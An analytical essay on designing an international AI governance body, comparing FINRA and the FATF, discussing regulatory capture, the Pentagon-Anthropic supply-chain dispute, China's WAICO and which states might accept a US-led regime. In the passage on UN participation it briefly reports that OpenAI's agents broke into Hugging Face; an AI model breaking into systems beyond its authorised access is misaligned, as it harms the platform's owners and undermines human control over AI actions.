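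Critics point to FINRA's failure to catch Bernard Madoff, who had once sat on the board of its predecessor, and Allen Stanford, who stole roughly $7 billion from investors. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's board reported that its examiners had missed warning signs about both men. Several people had warned the regulator about Stanford years before his scheme collapsed. Capture could explain these failures, but poor skills and divided responsibilities explain them at least as well. The SEC, which doesn't depend on brokers' fees, also missed Madoff despite repeated and detailed warnings.

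Defenders reply that industry funding pays for more inspections. In the late 2010s, FINRA and the SEC together examined about half of all brokers each year, while the SEC alone examined about one in seven of the investment advisers it supervises directly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* attributes FINRA's legitimacy to its thousands of members and its public-interest directors, who can keep a few firms from taking over.

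### A standards body for six companies

Hassabis wanted industry money for his proposed body because it would have to hire world-class staff and pay for large-scale tests. By July the White House was reviewing a plan, also modeled on FINRA, that the Treasury secretary was involved in developing. That autumn, while the three labs were working on their joint body, President Trump and the heads of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI) signed an accord that encourages the companies to meet regularly and set safety standards. Vinh Nguyen, a former AI chief at the National Security Agency who wrote the second of the Council on Foreign Relations articles, expected the companies to treat the accord as permission to regulate themselves.

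If all members paid equal fees, FINRA would lose about 0.03 percent of its income if one of its 3,000 member firms left. A body with six members would lose 17 percent, and a body with three would lose a third. The director of a small body would think hard before failing a model from a company that pays a sixth of the staff's salaries.

The July article from the Council on Foreign Relations compares industry funding to the fees that credit-rating agencies took from the banks whose mortgage bonds they rated. The agencies lost the public's trust in the 2008 crisis. Banks could also switch agencies if they disliked a rating, whereas brokers can't switch from FINRA to a more lenient regulator. An AI body with voluntary membership has the same problem as the rating agencies, because developers can leave if they dislike its findings. Mandatory testing would remove that problem, but it would also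 make control of the body more valuable.

In September, Aidan Gomez, the head of the competing Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times. Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to President Trump, used the term "regulatory capture" for a different plan, the legislation that Amodei proposed in November. That plan would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

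Both critics have interests of their own, as the labs do, so the argument has to be judged on its merits. Its serious version is that fixed compliance costs can protect the largest firms, even if everyone who wrote the rules was sincere. If testing a model costs $20 million (an invented figure), that is trivial for a company that spends $10 billion a year and fatal for one that spends $50 million. A high threshold, like the one in California's law, addresses much of this objection. Amodei's plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training, which suggests that the aim is not to control the regulator.

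None of this is capture yet, because the body does not exist. Once it does, outsiders could look for signs of capture by checking whether its thresholds rise whenever a founding member is about to cross them, whether it fails small developers' models for faults it accepts in those of large developers, and whether it judges open-weight models dangerous on weaker evidence than it requires for closed ones.

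The shortage of experts can also lead to capture, though less visibly. Most people who can test frontier models work for the companies that build them, or did until recently. Britain's AISI recruited its chief scientist from Google DeepMind, and the first head of AI safety at its American counterpart had worked at OpenAI. Both were good appointments, and a rule against hiring from the labs would leave a testing body with few people able to do the work. But staff who expect to return to a lab, or who hold its shares, have a reason not to offend it. They also tend to share its view of which risks matter. Nguyen expects the companies, left to themselves, to measure automated AI research, dangerous capabilities and control over models, and to neglect leaks of personal data and harm to children.

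Governments can reduce this dependence by paying salaries closer to the industry's, making staff sell their shares, and imposing a waiting period before anyone moves to a company they have tested. But a year is a long time in AI, so a waiting period of that length would deter some of the best candidates.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

A sponsor could also use an AI body against a company. In 2026 Anthropic asked the US Department of Defense for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit.

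Two courts have ruled on the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which were made under two different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

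A dispute like this could easily reach a standards body. If the body certifies models under US government oversight, officials angry with a lab could press for a slow review or a failing grade. They could do this without faking a result, because there is no settled way to measure a frontier model's safety and any large model has faults. Other governments could not tell whether the body's warnings reflected real safety problems or a grudge, particularly after the June access order. However, the courts did restrain the government once, and Anthropic was still among the six companies in the autumn accord despite its dispute with one department.

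The FATF largely avoids this problem because it rates countries. Its plenary did not have to vote on HSBC when American prosecutors fined the bank. An AI body that evaluated states and left the models to national regulators would have the same protection. This is a good argument for Trager and colleagues' proposal to certify countries.

The appeals court's reasoning may trouble other governments more than the dispute itself does. If a developer's continuing influence over its model is a risk to the American military, it is also a risk to a French hospital or an Indian tax office that uses the same model. Those governments also have to worry that Washington can give the developer orders.

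### Safeguards

The FATF has several of the usual protections against politicization and capture, but it lacks an appeal.

| Safeguard | FATF | FINRA |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating leadership | Yes, presidents serve two years | Board terms are limited |
| Money from outside the regulated industry | Yes, member states pay | No, brokers pay |
| Published criteria | Yes, for evaluations and referrals | Yes, and the SEC approves the rules |
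| Independent appeal | No | Yes, to the SEC and then the courts |
| Check on abuse of the standards | Since 2025 | SEC oversight |

A rotating presidency stops one country from setting the agenda for long. The FATF presidency passed from Germany to Singapore, Mexico and Britain in a few years, and FATF summaries show that each president brought their own program. Rotation does less to limit the influence of permanent staff, and nothing to limit the influence of a member whose cooperation everyone needs.

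Outside funding is harder for AI than for money laundering, because testing frontier models requires expensive computing. The July article from the Council on Foreign Relations suggests that only neutral money should pay for the people who define "safe" and "tested", while the labs pay for shared testing equipment that any evaluator could use. This is sensible, since a company gains much more from writing the definition of a dangerous model than from owning the servers that test for one. But if the neutral money came from a single government, capture by that government would replace capture by the labs. Dues from many states, on a scale like the FATF's, would protect the body better.

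Published criteria work best against politicization, but they also make capture easier to see, because outsiders can compare the rule with the decision and ask who gained from the rule. The criteria need to refer to something definite. A hostile member would struggle to misapply "requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days", while "manages frontier risks adequately" would let members list almost anyone.

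The most useful addition would be a right of appeal. An AI body could let a listed state appeal to a panel of, for example, five experts from countries with no stake in the dispute. The panel would decide only whether the body had followed its own criteria, not how dangerous the state's models were. If the body had not followed them, the panel would send the decision back. The listing could stay in force during the review, which might take about 60 days, so that a guilty state could not use the appeal to gain time. If Pakistan had been able to appeal to such a panel when the Financial Action Task Force listed it in 2018, the task force's members would have had to explain why they could not wait for Pakistan's evaluation.

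The anchor state would also have to accept rulings against it. The World Trade Organization's appeals body ruled against the United States many times. From 2017 the United States blocked the appointment of new judges, and in December 2019 the body had too few left to hear a case.

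## Which states would accept the regime, and on what terms

In 2001 the Philippines passed a money laundering law just before the FATF's countermeasures were due to start. Its compliance doesn't show whether it accepted the FATF's right to make the rule, which matters once the threat fades. States that follow AI rules only because they need American chips can stop when they find another supplier, but they have a reason to continue if they think the rules are fairly made. The American lead in chips may not last much beyond 2030, so a US-anchored regime would need many states to accept it by then.

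### When an institution has the right to make rules

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it actually has that right. An opinion poll could settle whether the FATF is legitimate in the sociological sense, but not whether it is in the normative sense.

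Ruling here means making rules and using penalties or benefits to get others to follow them. If an institution has the right to rule, the states under it have some reason to follow a rule because the institution made it, even if they would have written it differently. The same is true of someone who has agreed to a club's rules.

They don't require an institution to be fully just to be legitimate, because governments disagree about what a just AI order would look like, and no order would ever exist if each government held out for its own version. They also reject the usual diplomatic view that an institution is legitimate if states consented to it. Many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimate authority to pass on, and requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. The consent of democracies counts for more, but a weak democracy often can't realistically stay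 out, and democracies tend to neglect foreigners' interests. Global democracy isn't currently possible, since there is no world electorate or shared public debate.

Their own standard has several parts:

- Democracies that respect rights keep consenting to the institution.
- The institution doesn't persist in violating basic human rights.
- It provides benefits that states could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do much better.
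- Its conduct roughly matches its stated procedures and goals.
- It gives outsiders the information to judge all this, and lets them challenge its goals and the question of whom it answers to.

An institution that falls short on one criterion can still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough. The requirement to disclose information is stricter, because outsiders rarely have any other way to check the other criteria. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic look at the car, in which case the buyer is entitled to assume the worst.

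Political scientists often use Fritz Scharpf's distinction between input legitimacy, which comes from fair procedure, such as a vote or a hearing for those affected, and output legitimacy, which comes from good results. Buchanan and Keohane's standard requires some of both. An AI body that prevented an engineered epidemic would win a lot of support even if only six countries ran it. But it is hard to prove that a body prevented an epidemic, so a new AI body would have to rely heavily on fair procedure in its early years.

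### How the FATF measures up

The FATF lists 38 member jurisdictions, including Russia, whose membership it has suspended. The European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council hold two more seats. The members together make the rules for 205 jurisdictions. South Africa is the only African member, although 22 African countries went on the grey list in the last round of evaluations.

A small country that carried out every FATF Recommendation might still not qualify for membership. According to U4, an anti-corruption research center in Norway, a candidate must also be "strategically important," which depends on factors such as its population, GDP and banking sector. Otudor and Bagheri (2023), in *Legitimacy of power exercised by FATF under international law*, argue that this requirement looks discriminatory and could reduce compliance, and they want the FATF to open its membership. That would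 be fairer but would make consensus among 205 jurisdictions very hard to reach. Letting each regional body choose two or three voting members would be a workable compromise.

*Networked Governance, Peer Review and Democratic Accountability*, by Corbett, Edgar and Svetiev, describes a common scholarly view that the FATF is undemocratic even inside its member countries, because it lets governments write foreign standards into national law without real oversight by the legislature. The paper's example, Australia, suggests that these critics overstate the FATF's power. The FATF called for rules on lawyers, accountants and estate agents in 2003, and Australia did not pass them until 2024.

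The FATF's claim to legitimacy from results is no stronger, because nobody has shown convincingly that its standards reduce crime. It does better on information, since it publishes its criteria and evaluations, but outsiders can't read what members said when they decided to list a country. Buchanan and Keohane cite the IMF of the 1990s as an example of inconsistency, because it relaxed enforcement for borrowers with rich and powerful patrons. The FATF's numerical thresholds protect it from the crudest form of this favoritism, though powerful friends have still helped some countries.

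The FATF gets a great deal of compliance with only moderate legitimacy, but it has needed some. It suspended its first black list even though the list had greatly improved compliance. Hülsse (2008), in *Even clubs can't do without legitimacy*, takes this as a sign that even a club that can coerce outsiders needs them to think it has the right to. The history mostly fits, since the IMF had objected to the FATF's method of listing. However, about half of the listed countries had already made enough reforms to be removed by the end of 2002, so the FATF also had less need for the list.

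An AI body would probably need more legitimacy than the FATF has. RUSI's *The Future of the Financial Action Task Force* observes that the FATF benefited from obscurity until recently. Few voters know it exists. Presidents already give speeches about who should govern AI, so an AI body would have to defend its first controversial decision in public.

### How Russia, China and India got in

The FATF began as a group of rich, mostly Western countries. Between 2003 and 2010 it admitted three large powers that could have led opposition to it.

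| | Observer | Member | What it did first | Influence since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 2002 | 2003 | Passed a money laundering law and got off the black list | Presidency in 2013–14, suspended in 2023 |
| China | 2005 | 2007 | Promised to adopt the Recommendations, then passed its first general money laundering law | Presidency in 2019–20 |
| India | 2006 | 2010 | Tightened its law and passed through an evaluation | Vice-presidency from July 2026 |

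Russia started furthest from membership. The FATF blacklisted it in June 2000, removed it from the list in October 2002 and admitted it in June 2003, the same year as South Africa (FATF's *Russian Federation*). Months before a FATF mission had visited Moscow, the head of Russia's new financial monitoring agency said there could be "no doubts" about full membership (Money Laundering Bulletin's *Four good, two bad*). The full evaluation came only in 2008, five years after Russia joined.

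China had to promise more in advance. To become an FATF observer, it committed to the Recommendations, to an evaluation, and to taking an active part in the work regionally and worldwide. *FATF invite for China* reports that a European regulator had called China's participation "minimal" months earlier, and that FATF officials chose to engage anyway. India waited longest. It became an observer in November 2006, and the FATF then assessed it as part of its membership request, according to Governance Now's *India joins global club against financial frauds*. Assessors visited at the end of 2009, and the June 2010 plenary adopted their report and admitted India (domain-b's *India becomes full member of global financial watchdog FATF* (2010)).

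None of the three states had a say in the rules it had to adopt to join the FATF, but as a member each had the same formal voice as the United States. All three took part in the 2012 overhaul of the FATF's Recommendations and can judge evaluations of the United States. Russia and China also helped found a regional body, the Eurasian Group, which had its own experts at the FATF's plenary by 2010 (Eurasian Group's *FATF Plenary session and Working Group meetings were held in Amsterdam* (2010)).

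The founders of the Financial Action Task Force gave up some control when they admitted other states. Russia held the presidency when it annexed Crimea in March 2014, and ten years later China and India were among the members that kept Russia off the black list. But the task force's standards survived, and no rival body emerged to set anti-money-laundering standards.

### Whether an AI body could admit China later

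An AI body could copy the same steps, from observer status through an evaluation to a vote, but it would find China much harder to attract than the FATF did. In 2005 China's banks were opening up to the world and needed foreign banks to trust them. The FATF's rules also targeted people the Chinese government already wanted to catch, such as officials who stole public money and moved it abroad. AI rules would limit systems that the government itself may want to build, and the United States has much less leverage over China's labs than Western finance had over its banks.

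A body's purpose also affects how easily it can admit China later. The FATF was not founded to hold China back, but the coalition that Amodei reportedly proposed at Évian would combine safety with a chip trade that excludes China. To admit China, the coalition's members would have to give up that exclusion, one of their two reasons for joining.

By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, a body could be legitimate without China's consent because China is not a democracy. But without China, it would struggle to provide the benefit that justifies it. If Chinese labs trained whatever they liked, a limit on American and European labs would do little to prevent a catastrophe and might only change who caused it. A body that only tested models and shared the results would be less affected, since a French hospital benefits from knowing that an American model is safe, whatever Chinese labs do.

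A founding group that wanted China to join eventually could make that easier by keeping export controls in a separate agreement, offering China an observer's seat on the first day, and leaving the inspection rules unwritten until China was there to negotiate them. It could also set a date for revising the voting rules, as Intelsat's founders did. These steps would slow the start somewhat. The FATF took 18 years to admit China, and could wait that long because money laundering changes slowly.

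### China's own organization

China proposed its own organization, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025 but did not get formal approval at that year's conference. On July 16, 2026, two weeks after Altman called for a US-led forum, 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters.

The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The Asian founders include Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on July 31 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*,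 2026). By November there were 38 founding members. China was the first to ratify and was still working to get the organization running (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) describes the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as an independent body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to make AI beneficial, safe and equitable. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) adds the aim of wider access to AI technologies and services. Neither these accounts nor Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) mentions any power to test models, inspect data centers or penalize a member. In a post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, one scholar has proposed giving WAICO the authority to harmonize safety standards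 and monitor compliance. That would make it a very different organization. It would also be hard to reconcile with China's position, since Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* reports that China insists each member may develop AI in line with its own circumstances.

CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia, thinks that states join WAICO in the hope of receiving AI capabilities, and that American policy changes have made China look like the steadier partner. It expects WAICO to help China mostly by giving it a group of states that support its positions at the UN. Some members also have good reason to like an organization that has no list, because Iran is on the FATF's black list and Laos, Venezuela and Vietnam are on its grey list. This may have influenced their decision to join, though cheap technology is probably the bigger attraction.

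Xi Jinping's position on American leadership is that AI should not be a "solo performance" by one country. According to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a Chinese research institute contrasts an open and inclusive Chinese path with an American one of export controls and small exclusive groups. China has a stake in this argument, since it proposed WAICO, hosts it and ratified it first. But its objection to leadership by one country leaves room for the United States and China to lead together. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, sees both as competing to set the world's norms for AI, and a competitor may accept an equal role.

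### What the United States has agreed to

The labs want the United States to lead an international body, but the administration has not asked for one. On September 22 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). (Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence.) A year earlier the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already told the Security Council much the same.

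The administration is more willing to deal with China directly. After a summit in September, it announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay under human control (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a further agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included it.

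This is a long way from verification, because each government decides which incidents to report and an unwritten agreement can't be checked. It could still lead to a stronger agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and reached their first agreements limiting strategic missiles in 1972. Nine years would be a very long time in AI, but Washington and Beijing have at least begun with a subject on which both gain from honest reports.

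The United States will also join small groups on security. In November it agreed with eight partners to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks from China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). The accord is meant to protect the group's technology, and no reported provision would let a partner check an American lab.

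Judging by these choices, the administration will probably accept arrangements that it can leave, that bind others at least as much as the United States, and that give no outsider authority over American companies. Other states would find the last condition hardest to accept. A later administration might drop it, and the labs have asked for outside testing, but the American response to the FATF's findings on company ownership is not encouraging.

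### What allies and middle powers want

In June, Mark Carney warned against having only one option for AI, and the same week he reportedly agreed that the United States could take a lead role. These positions are compatible because Canada can follow American testing standards and still buy or build models elsewhere. A country with alternatives can also take part in an American-led body with less fear of it.

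The European drive for AI sovereignty reduces American leverage, so European governments would obey less readily. It might also make them more willing to accept the regime, because they would be joining by choice. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that consent means much when a state cannot realistically refuse.

Middle powers have also begun to act without waiting for Washington. On September 21, the day before Trump's speech, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI, as Aguirre notes. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, and Finland's, Alexander Stubb, then pressed for stronger controls at the General Assembly. A declaration is easy to make, and this one created no means of checking compliance. But the FATF also needed countries such as France to treat an American project as their own, and here a group of countries is asking for controls that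 the American government has refused.

Their most important term is probably guaranteed access to American chips and models, which the EU failed to get before joining Pax Silica. An AI body could write this guarantee into its rules. For example, the United States might promise not to cut off a member in good standing without 90 days' notice, published reasons and a chance to appeal. The rule could make an exception for emergencies, which would expire after two weeks unless the members renewed it. Under this rule, the June 2026 order would have needed the members' approval for its last four days.

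Middle powers would also want votes and the right to send assessors to labs in California. They have bargaining power because several of them make equipment and parts without which American labs could not get their chips. Some have also avoided committing to one side. Brazil and Indonesia signed the WAICO agreement and are FATF members, so they are willing to join a body that the United States helped to build, provided they have a say in its decisions.

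### Access and a voice for poorer states

Most poorer states have no frontier lab and will probably never have one. Their governments worry more about missing out on AI than about a training run on their own territory. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, note that many of these governments see AI governance as part of economic development, and that the United States and China compete for their support by offering help.

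In *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, Görgen (2026), an adviser at Brazil's development ministry, argues against leaving the rules to Washington. Poorer countries would supply data, energy, minerals and customers, and would lose jobs in the services they export, while companies in the United States and China took the gains. Institutions designed only by Washington and its allies would manage this change for their members and leave everyone else to cope. Görgen also points out that no legislature voted for the American arrangements of 2026. The argument applies to China too, but Görgen treats China much more gently.

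The UN gives these states a place to speak. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every member state can take part. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the signing of the WAICO agreement, told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table." The panel and the Dialogue cannot make rules, and both cover only civilian uses. Even so, the panel warned in September that existing safeguards were "unravelling," after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

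States such as Kenya and Jamaica have no vote in the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) on its rules or on which countries have broken them. Giving them a seat at a dialogue is easy but changes little. An AI body that evaluated these states could let their regions elect voting members from the start. It could also fund their regulators and offer cheap access to models and computing power as a right of membership. If access depended on good ratings, the countries with the fewest trained officials would lose it first, much as the FATF's grey list now consists mostly of poor countries.

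Weak states might be better off with a body that gives them few votes than with no body at all. Buchanan and Keohane argue that weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states inside an institution than from the same states acting alone. No institution constrained the June order, for example, and users in Nairobi lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else.

### One anchor, two anchors or the United Nations

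The three main ways to organize a regime would appeal to different states. The judgments here are based on what governments said and did in 2026 and are not forecasts.

| | United States as anchor | United States and China as anchors | UN body |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, if outsiders have no authority over its labs | Possibly, on narrow subjects | No |
| China | No, though it might observe | Possibly, as an equal | Yes to the forum, doubtful on inspections |
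| Allies and middle powers | Yes, with votes and guaranteed access | Yes to limits, but wary of a private deal | Yes to the forum, doubtful that it could enforce anything |
| Poorer states | Would mostly obey in return for access | Would mostly obey, with little say | Yes |

A regime anchored by one state could start soonest, because the testing institutes and the leverage already exist. It is well suited to common tests and incident reports, which help a state whether or not its rivals take part, but poorly suited to limits on training. American labs would have to hold back while Chinese labs did not, and the US administration would be unlikely to allow that.

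Two anchors, such as the United States and China, could agree on limits. L, which in the compliance model was the loss from being shut out, could then be the loss each would suffer if the other went back to racing. Suppose both put that loss at 15, with full compliance costing 10 and compliance for show costing 2, as before. Each does better by fully complying if the other has more than a 53 percent chance of catching false compliance. If leaders in either country don't fear the race, L falls below 10 and no amount of inspection will help. So an agreement would depend on how dangerous both governments think AI is and on how reliably inspections catch cheating.

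The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1967, and the treaty opened for signature a year later. Most other states joined, agreeing not to acquire nuclear weapons, at first for only 25 years, in return for promises of peaceful nuclear technology and disarmament talks. But China and France, which already had nuclear weapons and took no part in the drafting, stayed out until 1992, and India, which considered the treaty discriminatory, never joined. An AI deal between the United States and China could meet the same resistance from countries with growing AI industries, and Europeans would object to being left out of the negotiations.

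A UN body would have the fairest claim to speak for everyone, but under Buchanan and Keohane's standard it would also have to provide benefits. It would have no leverage unless the United States and China gave it some. Kerry and colleagues consider any central body premature and prefer a network of overlapping groups that can work at different speeds. They doubt that the United States and China will cooperate deeply at the UN, though in 2024 each supported the other's General Assembly resolution on AI. Their case for a network is persuasive for research and standards, where duplication does little harm. But relying on a network to limit training would be dangerous, because a lab that dislikes one group's rules could move to a country in another group.

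States can combine several arrangements. The United States and China could negotiate limits between themselves, a wider group with votes for its members could run tests and evaluate regulators, and the UN could handle scientific advice and access for poorer states. The risk is that these parts drift into rival standards, with WAICO's members following one set of rules and America's partners another. Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident would start to connect them while requiring little of each state. The US-China channel needs a definition, the network of safety institutes could test it, and any WAICO member could adopt it without admitting inspectors.
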